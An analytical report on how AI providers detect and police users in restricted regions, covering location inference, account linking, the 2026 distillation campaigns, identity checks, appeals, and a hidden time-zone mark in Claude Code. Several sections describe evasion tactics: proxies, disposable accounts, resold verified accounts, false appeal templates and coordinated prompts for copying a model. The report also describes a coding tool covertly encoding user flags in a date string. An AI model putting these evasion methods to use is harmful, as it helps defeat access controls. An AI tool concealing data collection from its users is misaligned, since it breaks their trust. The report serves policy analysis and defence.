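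Combining signals adds less evidence than it seems to, because Chinese emigrants in permitted countries tend to show several at once. Suppose 95% of users in China write in Chinese and 30% pay with a Chinese card, compared with 2% and 1% of permitted users. Writing in Chinese is then 47.5 times as common among users in China, and paying with a Chinese card is 30 times as common. If the two signals were unrelated within each group, the combination would be 1,425 times as common. But if 20% of permitted users who write in Chinese also pay with a Chinese card, the combination is only about 71 times as common. A provider that multiplied the two ratios would overstate the evidence twentyfold, and almost all the permitted users affected would be Chinese emigrants.

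### Inferring location from text

Some users write things that reveal their location, often without naming a place. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, give the example of someone who complains online about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer came from Melbourne, where drivers make this manoeuvre. In a longer example from *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), the writer mentions traffic near the Industrial Area roundabout, a mall that was crowded before the sunset prayer, and paying 28 for snacks and karak, a spiced tea. Together these details point to Qatar.

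Staab and colleagues tested nine language models on 520 Reddit profiles, asking them to infer eight personal attributes, including location, age and income. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its top three was right about 95% of the time. It was 240 times faster than human labellers and cost a hundredth as much. Removing personal details with anonymisation software did not prevent the inferences, because the models also used local phrases and context.

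The 85% figure is for all eight attributes combined, and it counts only cases where human labellers had found an answer. The labellers recorded 251 locations for the 520 profiles, even though the comments came from forums chosen because people were likely to reveal personal details there. A provider therefore should not expect to locate 85% of its users.

Khan, He and colleagues (2026) report similar accuracy three years later in *GraphProfiler*. Three methods scored between 86.7% and 88.7% across eight attributes on a set of synthetic profiles. These scores probably understate what is possible now, since all three methods used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. But the scoring was lenient on location, counting a guess as correct if it gave the right broader area. This matters less for a country rule, provided the broader area is no larger than a country.

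Khan and colleagues' own method cites the posts behind each guess. Human judges found that the cited posts supported the guess 85% of the time, compared with 33% for random posts by the same person. Such citations could help a provider's staff check why a model had placed someone in Minsk, for example by showing whether the message was about a bus ride home or a holiday.

Photographs that users upload may also help show where they are. *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025) tested models on images from Korea and found that adding captions with explicit clues raised the share that a Llama model placed within 20 km of the correct location from 28% to 83%. A shop sign or a file name in a screenshot may therefore be more useful to a provider than the scenery.

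Inferring location would be harder for a provider than it was for these researchers. People post on Reddit about their lives, but they often use an AI model for work, and a developer can debug code for months without mentioning where they live. Many prompts also concern places where the user is not, as a journalist in Warsaw may ask about Minsk every day. An emigrant's memories of a childhood in Shanghai are evidence of birthplace, which the researchers count as a separate attribute. Even a correct inference usually shows where someone lives, while a location rule depends on where they are today.

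What a user writes can be better evidence of whom they work for. Anthropic's September report describes one researcher whose messages to Claude showed that the work belonged to a state-supported programme, and another user who wrote quarterly progress reports for a national research programme with Claude's help. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 for breaking its regional policy. It cannot read every customer's prompts, because it has arrangements with some customers to store none. Anthropic lists abuse of those arrangements among the methods that state-linked researchers use to evade its controls.

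### Linking accounts

Evidence that is weak for one account can be strong when it recurs across hundreds. A provider can link accounts that share something unusual, such as a payment card, device key or internet address, and investigate each cluster of linked accounts together. A link is stronger evidence when the shared item is rare. Ten accounts with the same card number probably have one owner, but having cards from the same large bank is almost no evidence of a connection.

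A parent, a university laboratory or a small company may pay for several accounts, so shared payment does not prove resale. A shared IP address does not prove it either, because mobile operators and offices put many people behind one address. Both become suspicious when the accounts also have randomly generated email addresses, were opened within minutes of each other, and are registered to supposedly unrelated people.

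**Synchronised timing** comes from the way a large user divides work among accounts. Suppose an operator has a queue of a million requests and 500 accounts, each with a usage limit. Software sends each request to whichever account has capacity left, so the accounts speed up and slow down together. If the provider suspends one, the others take over its share, which does not normally happen among independent customers. Independent customers do all get busier on Monday mornings and stop during an outage, so the provider has to look for closer coordination than that.

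**Repeated prompts** can link accounts that share no payment card or address. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and provide complete reasoning. One such request is unremarkable, but Anthropic received similar prompts tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. A provider can find these matches by comparing only the fixed part of each prompt. It must first exclude text that popular software adds automatically, or it will link every user of the same coding tool.

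**Common infrastructure** includes servers, proxy services and the technical details that a client attaches to its requests. In one case, Anthropic traced an account's logins to proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used. The account had a random email address and US connections, and it sent tens of thousands of messages in a few days. It served more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller.

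In a joint advisory on Chinese companies copying American models, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026), also advise providers to look for subscriptions with unusually high use and new accounts that reach their limits immediately. A large business that has just signed up may do both. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that such checks can also misjudge researchers who test a model on thousands of questions.

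### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Anthropic first described linked accounts in detail on February 23, 2026, when it accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. The campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and produced over 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 per account. Anthropic attributed each campaign to a company "with high confidence", using internet addresses, request metadata (the technical details sent with each request), signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity.

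DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, at over 150,000 exchanges. Its accounts had identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, which suggested that software was dividing the work among them. Many prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer, or to grade answers against a list of criteria. Anthropic says it used request metadata to trace the accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek.

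Moonshot's campaign produced over 3.4 million exchanges, aimed at coding, data analysis and tool use. It used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made the coordination harder to detect. The metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

MiniMax made most of the exchanges, over 13 million. Anthropic detected this campaign while it was still running and compared its timing with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

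The companies reached Claude through reseller networks, which also sent requests for other customers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It mixed the bulk copying with unrelated requests and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. A provider that finds such a network still has to work out which activity came from which of the network's customers.

This account comes from Anthropic, which described the types of evidence but did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check how it linked a cluster of accounts to a named company. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion. VentureBeat pointed out that the company has campaigned for limits on chip sales to China and used the disclosure to argue for them. However, Lawfare notes that OpenAI and Google also reported attempts to copy their models that month. Google's case involved more than 100,000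 prompts sent to Gemini, according to The Hacker News.

None of the three Chinese companies had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. TechRadar reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington later denied similar charges, saying that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights".

In September, Anthropic described campaigns by seven Chinese companies. Alibaba's was the largest it had measured, at over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Four of the cases include enough detail to work out how heavily each account was used:

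| Company | Period | Requests | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Busiest day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

An account that sends 860 requests a day is busy enough to attract attention, though an honest developer using a coding agent could send as many. Six requests a day is ordinary. Any limit on individual accounts that exposed Moonshot's network would also have stopped a large share of normal customers, so the provider has to find the links between the accounts.

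Banning a cluster of accounts may not end the campaign. Alibaba first used nearly 5,000 accounts, with residential proxies, disposable email addresses and virtual cards. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second group. Some accounts in that group also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a shared account or proxy does not show that two requests came from the same company. Anthropic therefore now tries to identify the organisation behind a network before acting, instead of banning its accounts one at a time.

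Anthropic said it had seen no attempts to copy Mythos 5, which only vetted customers can use. Vetting may have cut off the anonymous accounts that these campaigns depend on. Or any copying may have been too small or too well hidden to notice.

The three US agencies' September 8 advisory named six companies, five of which also appear in Anthropic's two reports. It said that the copying had been going on since at least late 2024, "[l]ikely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction. The advisory cites disclosures by AI companies, so its support for Anthropic's claims is only partly independent.

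China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, commonly use distillation (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Anthropic agrees that distillation can be legitimate, but it objects to false accounts and access from a prohibited region. The ministry's defence of distillation does not address those objections.

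Some researchers are also sceptical. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that they pointed to a lack of evidence when US officials said in July that Moonshot had copied an American model to build Kimi K3. Evidence that a company sent requests to Claude would not by itself settle that dispute, which is about how much Claude's answers contributed to the finished model. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that the figures published so far do not measure how common distillation is in China's AI industry.

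### Cloud platforms, subsidiaries and other intermediaries

All these methods work less well when another company handles the user's requests. Many businesses reach a model through a cloud platform, which bills the customer and receives the connection. The AI provider may then see a request without the card, address or login history that would link it to other accounts. Reseller networks divide their traffic between Anthropic's own service and cloud platforms, so each company sees only part of it.

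Services that offer many models through one connection cause a similar problem. The US agencies say that some of these services automatically hide information about users. The agencies recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and these services compare their records. SecureWorld notes that competing AI companies have no established way to do this, and that the agencies did not say who would organise it or what legal protection participants would have.

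Anthropic increased its detection efforts after the reports about Ant Group and ByteDance, according to *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026). But account data are little help in detecting an overseas subsidiary. If it pays with a Singaporean card and its staff work Singaporean hours, the account data will be accurate and consistent, and only ownership records or a prompt that happens to mention the parent company would reveal the breach.

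AI providers pass the duty to check location on to companies that run products built on their models, because those companies, like gateway operators, can see their users' connections. Sourcegraph, which makes tools for searching and writing code, told customers in 2026 that it was strengthening its regional blocking, partly to meet its AI providers' requirements. It planned a temporary interruption for unsupported regions on August 14 and a permanent block after August 24. Customers had the ten days in between to discover, for example, that a contractor or an automated job was connecting from a blocked region.

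Sourcegraph has a reason to cooperate because it could lose access to the models it sells. But if one of its customers builds another service on Sourcegraph's, there is one more intermediary between the model's developer and the person typing the question.

In the worst case, the intermediary breaks the rule without the user knowing. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' questions to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi models. One user, probably linked to the Chinese military, had submitted surveillance footage from Chengdu. Anthropic says that DeepSeek did something similar, and that one forwarded conversation came from someone working with data from a Russian defence agency. A model reading those prompts might correctly infer that the writers were in China and Russia, but neither writer had tried to use Claude, and the accounts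 used to reach it belonged to someone else.

### Measuring the resale market

Most figures on resale come from the companies that want to stop it. Academic researchers have studied the market from the buyer's side, which gives an independent check on some of the companies' claims.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, searched the code behind research papers for unofficial services that sell access to language models without the provider's regional limits. They started with papers accepted at two AI conferences in 2024 and found 92 projects that called a language model over the internet, 21 of which used at least one such service. By following those services to other projects, they identified 17 services used in 187 papers, most of them by authors at institutions in places such as China. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 services. Eleven used freely available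 software for managing and reselling model access, so starting such a business takes little technical work.

Many buyers may not get the model they pay for. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model offerings from three of the services and found that 11 failed a test designed to identify a model from its answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% on a set of medical questions through the official service and about 37% through the unofficial ones. A provider that counted a reseller's customers would therefore overestimate how many people had reached the restricted model.

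In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, two much newer models. Answers differed noticeably from the official ones at 7 of the 10 cheaper services and 2 of the 10 that charged the official price or more. The difference between the two price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). When the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, 7 of 35 results changed, so a single test is weak evidence of how a reseller behaves over time. Different answers also do not prove that a reseller substituted another model, because it may have changed the instructions or settings.

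For identical requests, five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the units of text that a model reads) than the official service did. Wu and colleagues could not tell whether the resellers had added hidden text or reported false numbers. If they had added text, the model's provider would see the same long passage at the start of requests from many accounts and could use it to link those accounts. A provider could also buy access from a reseller, send a unique phrase and search its records for the account that submitted it.

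Neither study shows how large the market is. Zhang and colleagues covered researchers who publish their code, but not private buyers or companies. Wu and colleagues sent every request from the United States and chose services with English websites that accept cards or PayPal, which excludes many of the services that people in China are most likely to use.

### Detecting resale without proving location

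A provider can show that accounts belong to a reseller without knowing where anyone is. Shared payment cards, coordinated timing and repeated prompts are evidence that accounts are linked, and this evidence is just as strong if they are all in a permitted country. Most of Moonshot's 5,380 accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, but Anthropic could still identify them as one network and act against them, because its terms prohibit false identities and unauthorised resale everywhere.

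Evidence of resale is enough to enforce a contract, but it may not be enough under a government order like the one in June. If officials asked whether anyone in China had used a restricted model, evidence of resale would not show that. A reseller may have customers in Ohio who want a discount as well as customers in Shanghai who cannot get access any other way, and its records of who they are may be false or unavailable to the provider.

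Bulk copying can also happen without anyone using the model from a prohibited country. SenseTime, another of the companies in Anthropic's September report, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Those people had reached Claude through services that saved and sold what they wrote. Some of them may have been permitted customers, and an accurate location check would have let them through.

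Account linking is weakest against an individual acting alone who breaks a location rule. Someone in Minsk who has one account, pays with a relative's Polish card and asks a few questions a day through a VPN isn't part of a cluster of linked accounts. The provider has only that account's signals, and a Belarusian emigrant in Warsaw may produce the same ones.

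## Acting on a flag: follow-up checks, suspensions and appeals

A user in Minsk and a Belarusian emigrant in Warsaw may trigger the same alarm, though only the user in Minsk is breaking the rule. A provider can act on the alarm at once or first run a follow-up check, such as asking for an identity document. The right choice depends on what share of flagged accounts really break the rule, which can be low even when the detector seems accurate.

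### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, and people in excluded countries use 5,000 of them. A detector catches 90% of these violators and wrongly flags 1% of permitted users. It therefore flags 4,500 violators and 9,950 permitted users. Its precision is

4,500 / (4,500 + 9,950) = 31%

More than two-thirds of the flagged accounts belong to permitted users. There are 199 permitted accounts for every violating account, so wrongly flagging even 1% of the permitted accounts produces more false alarms than correct flags.

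Suppose the provider runs a second check on the flagged accounts only. This check also flags 80% of the violators and 2% of the permitted users among them.

| Stage | Violators | Permitted users | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 5,000 | 995,000 | 0.5% |
| After the first check | 4,500 | 9,950 | 31% |
| After the second check | 3,600 | 199 | 95% |

If the provider suspends everyone still flagged after the second check, it will suspend about 18 violators for each permitted user. However, 1,400 violators will keep their access because the first check missed 500 and the second cleared 900.

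These results also depend on how common violations are. With only 500 violators among the million accounts, the same two checks would leave 360 violators and 200 permitted users flagged, a precision of 64%. If enforcement works and violators leave, each flag becomes less reliable even though the detector hasn't changed. If the provider repeats both checks every month and different permitted users fail each time, it will wrongly suspend nearly 2,400 of them in a year.

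**Shared causes of error** can undo much of the gain from a second check. The 95% figure assumes the second check clears 98% of the permitted users flagged by the first. A provider can't confirm that rate by testing the second check on ordinary users, because the people who failed the first check may be unusual in a way that also affects the second.

For example, suppose the first detector gives weight to language and payment cards, and 40% of the permitted users it flags, or 3,980 people, are emigrants from excluded countries. If the provider treats a passport from one of those countries as confirmation, it will wrongly confirm all 3,980. Even if it clears everyone else and confirms 3,600 violators, its precision will be 47%. The passport adds little evidence because language and payment cards already indicate where a person came from. Timing the replies of an attested phone would be a better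 second check. An emigrant with a slow connection might fail it, but no more often than a neighbour with the same connection.

### Choosing a response

A provider doesn't need the same certainty for every response. Let p be the probability that a flagged account breaks the rule, H the harm of leaving a violator alone, and W the harm of applying the response to a permitted user. If the response stops the violator, it does more good than harm when

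p > W / (W + H)

If a provider considers a wrongful suspension ten times as bad as leaving one violator alone, it should suspend only when p is above 91%. For a request that takes a permitted user a few seconds, W might be a tenth of H, which would lower the threshold to 9%. In the example, a flag from the first check would justify the request but not the suspension.

| Response | Evidence that would justify it | Cost to a permitted user |
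|---|---|---|
| Log the signal | One weak sign, such as a foreign time zone | Nothing the user would notice |
| Ask for a fresh attestation | A new device, an expired result or an impossible journey | A few seconds, if the client supports it |
| Demand an identity document | Doubt about who holds the account, such as a link to a reseller | Delay and some loss of privacy |
| Fall back to a less capable model | A follow-up check that the user failed or could not complete | Worse answers |
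| Suspend the account | Agreement between checks with different causes of error, or strong links to a banned network | Loss of a paid service and perhaps of work |
| Report to the authorities | Evidence of an offence by an identified person or organisation | A possible investigation |

The follow-up check should address the specific doubt that raised the flag. A fresh attestation can show whether a session has moved to another device, but an impostor operating an enrolled laptop from abroad will pass it. An identity document is useful if 30 accounts with different names seem to have one owner, but much less so if the only question is whether a known customer is in Warsaw or Minsk.

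Some users would also rank these responses differently. Someone asking a chatbot for recipes may prefer using a weaker model to showing a passport, while a developer in the middle of a project may prefer to show the passport. A provider could offer both options when its rules allow.

According to *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, Anthropic sometimes pauses a whole organisation because of unusual activity, even when a member's own account is in good standing. If one contractor at a company of 200 people connects from a blocked country, removing the contractor's access would stop the breach without interrupting everyone else's work. Pausing the whole company makes more sense if the company itself appears to be reselling access or to have an excluded owner.

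A provider needs the strongest evidence before reporting a user to the authorities, because the consequences of a report are harder to undo than those of a suspension. In the example, reporting everyone still flagged after the second check would give investigators the names of 199 people who had done nothing wrong. A person should review each case first, using evidence beyond the score that triggered the alarm.

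### A legal ban and a company's own policy

Anthropic wrote its own regional policy, so it can decide how much doubt to tolerate. It can let a flagged subscriber keep working during a check, or excuse a tourist who opened a laptop in Beijing. It can also accept 1,400 undetected violators to spare thousands of permitted users.

When the restriction is a legal ban, each answer to an excluded person may be a separate violation, and US regulators can ordinarily impose civil penalties for an unlicensed export even if the exporter didn't know about it. The provider therefore has a reason to cut off access first and investigate afterwards.

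The provider might also act when either check flags an account, rather than requiring both. If it runs both checks from the example on every account and their errors are unrelated, it catches 4,900 of the 5,000 violators but also flags about 29,700 permitted users, so precision falls to 14%. A stricter provider could block everyone who has not proved that they are allowed to use the model, of which the June shutdown was the extreme case. If 5% of permitted users could not or would not supply the proof, 49,750 of them would lose access.

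The choice of fallback model also depends on who set the rule. The June order named two models, so Anthropic could have moved a flagged user to an older one. Anthropic's own policy excludes people in unsupported regions from all its services, so giving them a weaker Claude model would still breach it. The company could tolerate that for a few days while it checked the flag, but not permanently.

US export rules generally treat being aware that something is highly probable as knowing it, so a provider that collected warnings and never looked at them could be in a worse position than one that investigated. A provider that finds a violation of export law can disclose it to BIS voluntarily, which usually counts in its favour. A breach of company policy alone, such as a tourist's session in Beijing, would not normally give the provider anything to report.

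*The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its October filing for a stock-market listing that future US rules could restrict service to customers linked to China and require technical access controls. Such rules could make part of the company's policy a legal duty and leave it less room to give users the benefit of the doubt.

### What an identity document proves

A passport is good evidence of nationality, and a live selfie helps show that the person presenting it is its holder. Under the June order, a US passport would have been enough to clear a user, but a foreign passport would not have been enough to exclude one, because the user might also be a US citizen or have a green card.

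Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* also lists driving licences as accepted documents. A Texas licence shows that the state issued it to the person in the photograph, but not that the person is American, since foreigners who live lawfully in Texas can get one.

None of these documents shows where the holder is now. Someone with a Russian passport issued in 2022 can photograph it and take a selfie in either Moscow or Wellington. Anthropic's list of what an individual needs contains a photo ID and a phone with a camera, but no residence permit or other proof of address. Even a residence permit would show only that someone is allowed to live in a country, not that they are there.

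Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic can use these to search company registers and apply its ownership rule, although a subsidiary's registration may not show who owns its parent. An individual's passport doesn't list their employer, so it doesn't help Anthropic enforce its ban on employees of excluded firms.

A document check also doesn't show who uses the account afterwards. After Anthropic introduced the checks, sellers on Telegram offered accounts they claimed had already passed, according to *Claude封号简史* (2026), a history of Claude bans on the Chinese site Huxiu. A provider could ask for another selfie at unpredictable times, which would make such accounts less valuable to a buyer who doesn't look like the registered owner.

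To learn about location as well, the provider could have the user take the selfie in an attested app and check the phone's position and reply time at the same moment. This would link an identified person to a place, but only at the time of the check.

### Identity checks on Claude in 2026

Anthropic began introducing identity checks in April. That week, the co-founder of a Beijing AI startup lost access to Claude Code and switched to OpenAI's Codex, according to The Information. The co-founder did not know whether the new checks were the cause. OpenAI excluded customers in the same countries but did not require such checks at the time, so the episode suggests that stricter enforcement by one provider may send some violators to a competitor.

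In June, Anthropic announced a privacy policy that covered scans of identity documents, selfies and measurements of facial geometry. Persona, an outside company, carries out the identity checks. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman, the checks applied to a small group of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned. They were meant to give these users a chance to appeal instead of an outright suspension. Anthropic's help page describes a wider use, including access to "certain capabilities" and routine platform integrity checks, so a request for identification does not prove that Anthropic suspects the user of anything.

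From October 1, users in Russia reported losing their accounts, according to *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026), an article from The Moscow Times' Russian service. Anthropic's letters cited suspicious signals. One of the users was Roman Maresov, an e-commerce executive at the Russian technology company Yandex, and another said they had paid $200 a month for more than a year. A long payment history does not make someone eligible, though it may make a ban feel unfair. If these users were in Russia, the bans were consistent with the policy.

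Later complaints came from people who said they lived elsewhere. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen in New Zealand, a supported country, on a four-year visa who used Claude for work and personal projects. Two days after paying for a subscription, the user uploaded a Russian passport and immediately lost access. People with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia described similar experiences. Another user could export old chats, but an appeal did not restore the account.

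The user in Georgia published a letter from Anthropic saying that automated systems had found "a large number of signals" and that staff had reviewed them. The letter did not specify what the user had done. Tech Times UK notes that nobody had independently confirmed the letter was authentic or shown that nationality alone caused the bans.

The timing is some evidence that the passports mattered, because coincidence is not a very convincing explanation if several users lost access immediately after an upload. But Anthropic may have collected the other signals earlier and waited for the identity check before deciding. An earlier version of Anthropic's help page listed "[a]ccount creation from an unsupported location" among the reasons for a ban after verification. Someone who opened an account in Moscow and later moved to Wellington could therefore be banned without a nationality rule, even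 though their current location is permitted.

The reports about Chinese passports are mixed, so they don't settle the question either. EconoTimes reports that one user said that their account passed a check on October 31 but that Anthropic closed it after a second check on November 12.

Anthropic had not commented on the Russian complaints when Meduza and Tech Times UK covered them. To find out whether nationality affects its decisions, the company could compare flagged users in the same country who have similar account histories but different nationalities. Public complaints can't replace that comparison because people who pass a check have little reason to post about it.

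### Appeals

A useful appeal lets a permitted user supply evidence that could change the decision. Anthropic's age check comes close to this. If Anthropic suspects that a user is under 18, the user can have an outside service, Yoti, estimate their age from a selfie or check a document. In *Age assurance on Claude*, Anthropic promises to restore the account of anyone who passes.

No comparable document can prove where a user was. A user in Wellington could send a rental contract and a residence visa, but these would not rule out a recent trip to Moscow. A provider could let the user run an attested location check during the appeal, which would show that they are in New Zealand now. The provider would still have to decide how much weight to give that result if the suspicious session took place two weeks earlier.

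Anthropic directs banned users to an appeal form that they can open only after logging in, and warns that replies are taking longer than normal. Someone with a hobby project may be able to wait, but a company whose software depends on the model may have to move to another provider before anyone reads its appeal. Staffing is a constraint. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, or about 2,200 a day. If each took 15 minutes, the company would need roughly 70 reviewers working eight hours a day, seven days a week.

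No AI Lockout, a users' campaign, wants each appeal to get a real review and a real reason. But a detailed reason also helps people who evade the rule. When Anthropic published an article in October about detecting distillation, a Chinese blogger pointed out within four hours that it also gave ordinary users hints on avoiding bans, according to Huxiu. A reasonable compromise is to name the rule and the kind of evidence that would answer the suspicion, without listing the detection signals. An honest user can respond to "We believe that someone used this account from an unsupported region in October" more easily than to a general reference to the usage policy.

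### Why the published figures give no error rate

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, according to its transparency page, updated in July (Anthropic, 2026). The number of bans was nearly eight times that of the previous half-year, when Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans.

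The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to almost 11%. This could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, that its reviewers became more generous, or that more of the people who appealed had good cases. The totals are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

The figures also can't show how often Anthropic wrongly bans someone for their location, because they combine every kind of breach. The 11.4 million may include spammers, children and subscribers in Minsk. EconoTimes reports that by November 12 Anthropic had not released the number of identity checks or of accounts closed after them.

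Even for bans in general, the number of reversals is a poor measure of error, because users appealed only about 3.5% of the bans. Anthropic would have wrongly banned 42,000 accounts if its only mistakes were the bans it reversed, or about 1.2 million if the success rate among appeals applied to all bans. Neither assumption is justified. Some honest users give up or open another account, while a reseller that has lost thousands of accounts may appeal as many as it can.

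A successful appeal does not prove innocence. Since at least 2024, Chinese users have shared an appeal template in which the writer claims to be an American who used a proxy during a business trip to China. One person recovered an account after using the community's templates, and another reportedly succeeded with the single sentence "I use it for coding." Under the current policy, a user who gave the template's excuse would be admitting a breach, because it places them in China.

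The number of bans also doesn't measure how many violators Anthropic missed. Huxiu describes a user whose three accounts all still worked despite a Shanghai time zone, a Chinese-language computer and a note in Claude's memory saying that the user was in mainland China. One case can't show how common this is, but even complete appeals records would not include such accounts.

Anthropic reported in its October article a false-positive rate below 0.1% for a two-stage system that detects requests associated with distillation. This rate cannot be applied to location detection because distillation does not depend on where the user is.

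Customers who broke Anthropic's usage policies or commercial terms accounted for an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to the company's October filing, cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). The estimate covers what these customers paid before Anthropic limited or ended their access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports total revenue of $33.242 billion for the period, so these customers paid between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion.

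Huxiu suggests that Chinese users contributed a considerable part of this money, but the filing does not identify the customers. A few companies copying the model at scale could pay more than thousands of individuals with VPNs. The percentage covers only breaches that Anthropic found, and Anthropic says the figure may change as monitoring improves. A higher figure next year could result from more violations or better detection.

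Anthropic expanded its detection systems in August and September and warned in the filing that cutting off violators could slow its growth. It also expects some violators to return through replacement accounts, so the number of banned accounts is higher than the number of people and organisations it has removed.

To estimate an error rate for location enforcement, Anthropic would need to investigate a random sample of location bans, including those nobody appealed, and a random sample of accounts it had never flagged. In the example at the start, the first check misses 500 violators among 985,550 unflagged accounts, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain only about five. Test accounts would be cheaper. The company could recruit volunteers in known places, including emigrants in permitted countries and people in excluded ones, and count how often it made the right decision. The results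 would still miss organised groups, which are unlikely to volunteer.

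## Privacy costs and ways to reduce them

Even a check that makes no mistakes takes some privacy from honest users, because the provider has to collect evidence about everyone to find the few who break the rule. Users tend to object more strongly when they discover the collection themselves, as happened at the end of June 2026, when developers found the hidden time-zone check in Claude Code.

### The hidden check in Claude Code

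Claude Code normally sends requests straight to Anthropic, but a user can set a different server address, such as that of an employer's gateway or a reseller. *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (Thereallo, 2026), an analysis of the program's code, showed that the check ran only when a user had done this. The check compared the address with a list of domains and with eleven keywords, such as "deepseek" and "zhipu". It also tested whether the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Ürümqi. *Anthropic 回应 Claude Code 暗藏代码检测中国用户* (杨, 2026) reported that the domain list had 147 entries, including Chinese companies, AI labs and many resellers.

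The tool hid the results in the sentence that gives the model today's date. If the time zone was Chinese, the tool changed the hyphens in the date to slashes. The apostrophe in "Today's" took one of four nearly identical forms, depending on whether the address matched a domain, a keyword, both or neither. The sentence thus encoded three yes-or-no answers. A reseller that forwarded the request to Anthropic also forwarded these hidden answers, probably without noticing.

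The check first appeared in version 2.1.91, released on April 2, and the release notes did not mention it, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, called it "an experiment" that Anthropic had started in March to prevent unauthorised resale and distillation. He said the team had since built stronger defences and had been meaning to remove the check. Semafor's *Anthropic rolls back China tracking code* (2026) confirmed on July 1 that Anthropic was removing it, and 杨 says the version without it was released on July 2.

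Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) suggests the US order of June 12 may have prompted the check, but this doesn't fit a March launch. Alibaba told its employees to stop using Anthropic's tools from July 10, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns* (2026). Anthropic's rules already barred those employees from using the tools.

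Thereallo accepts that a reseller's address is a useful signal but objects to the concealment. A coding tool can read a developer's files and run commands, so the developer has to trust it. Thereallo would have preferred a labelled field that Anthropic documented. The Reddit user who first exposed the check called it "a fundamental violation of user trust". Both pointed out that a skilled adversary could easily avoid the check. Thereallo concludes that it mostly affected developers with unusual but legitimate arrangements, such as research groups and companies with internal gateways.

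The argument for secrecy is that a reseller handles the request before Anthropic does, and could delete or falsify a labelled field after reading the documentation. A hidden mark works until someone finds it, which took about three months in this case. This justifies hiding the list of domains and the form of the mark, but it is a weaker reason to hide the check's existence. Anthropic could have said that Claude Code looks for unauthorised gateways without explaining how. Some resellers would have started searching sooner, but a company with an internal gateway would have known to ask about the check.

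### What each check reveals

The Claude Code check sent very little information about each user. Most of the other checks a provider might use reveal more.

| Evidence | What it can reveal about an honest user | Who holds it | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device key or certificate | That one device connects on different days, perhaps to several accounts | The AI provider or an employer | Often as long as the device stays registered |
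| Precise location | Home, workplace, visits to a clinic or a place of worship | The AI provider or a location-checking company | The provider decides, and could delete it after the check |
| Identity document and selfie | Name, date of birth, often nationality, and the shape of the face | For Claude, an outside company, Persona | No published period |
| Typing and remote-control records | Working hours, and sometimes a disability | Usually the employer | The employer decides |
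| Prompts and answers | Whatever the user writes about, including health and work | The AI provider | Up to two years for some flagged Claude chats |

A device key lets the provider connect accounts that share it. This is useful for linking a reseller's accounts, but it also intrudes on other users' privacy. For example, someone in Toronto may use the same key for a work account and a separate account for questions about an illness, which the provider could then connect.

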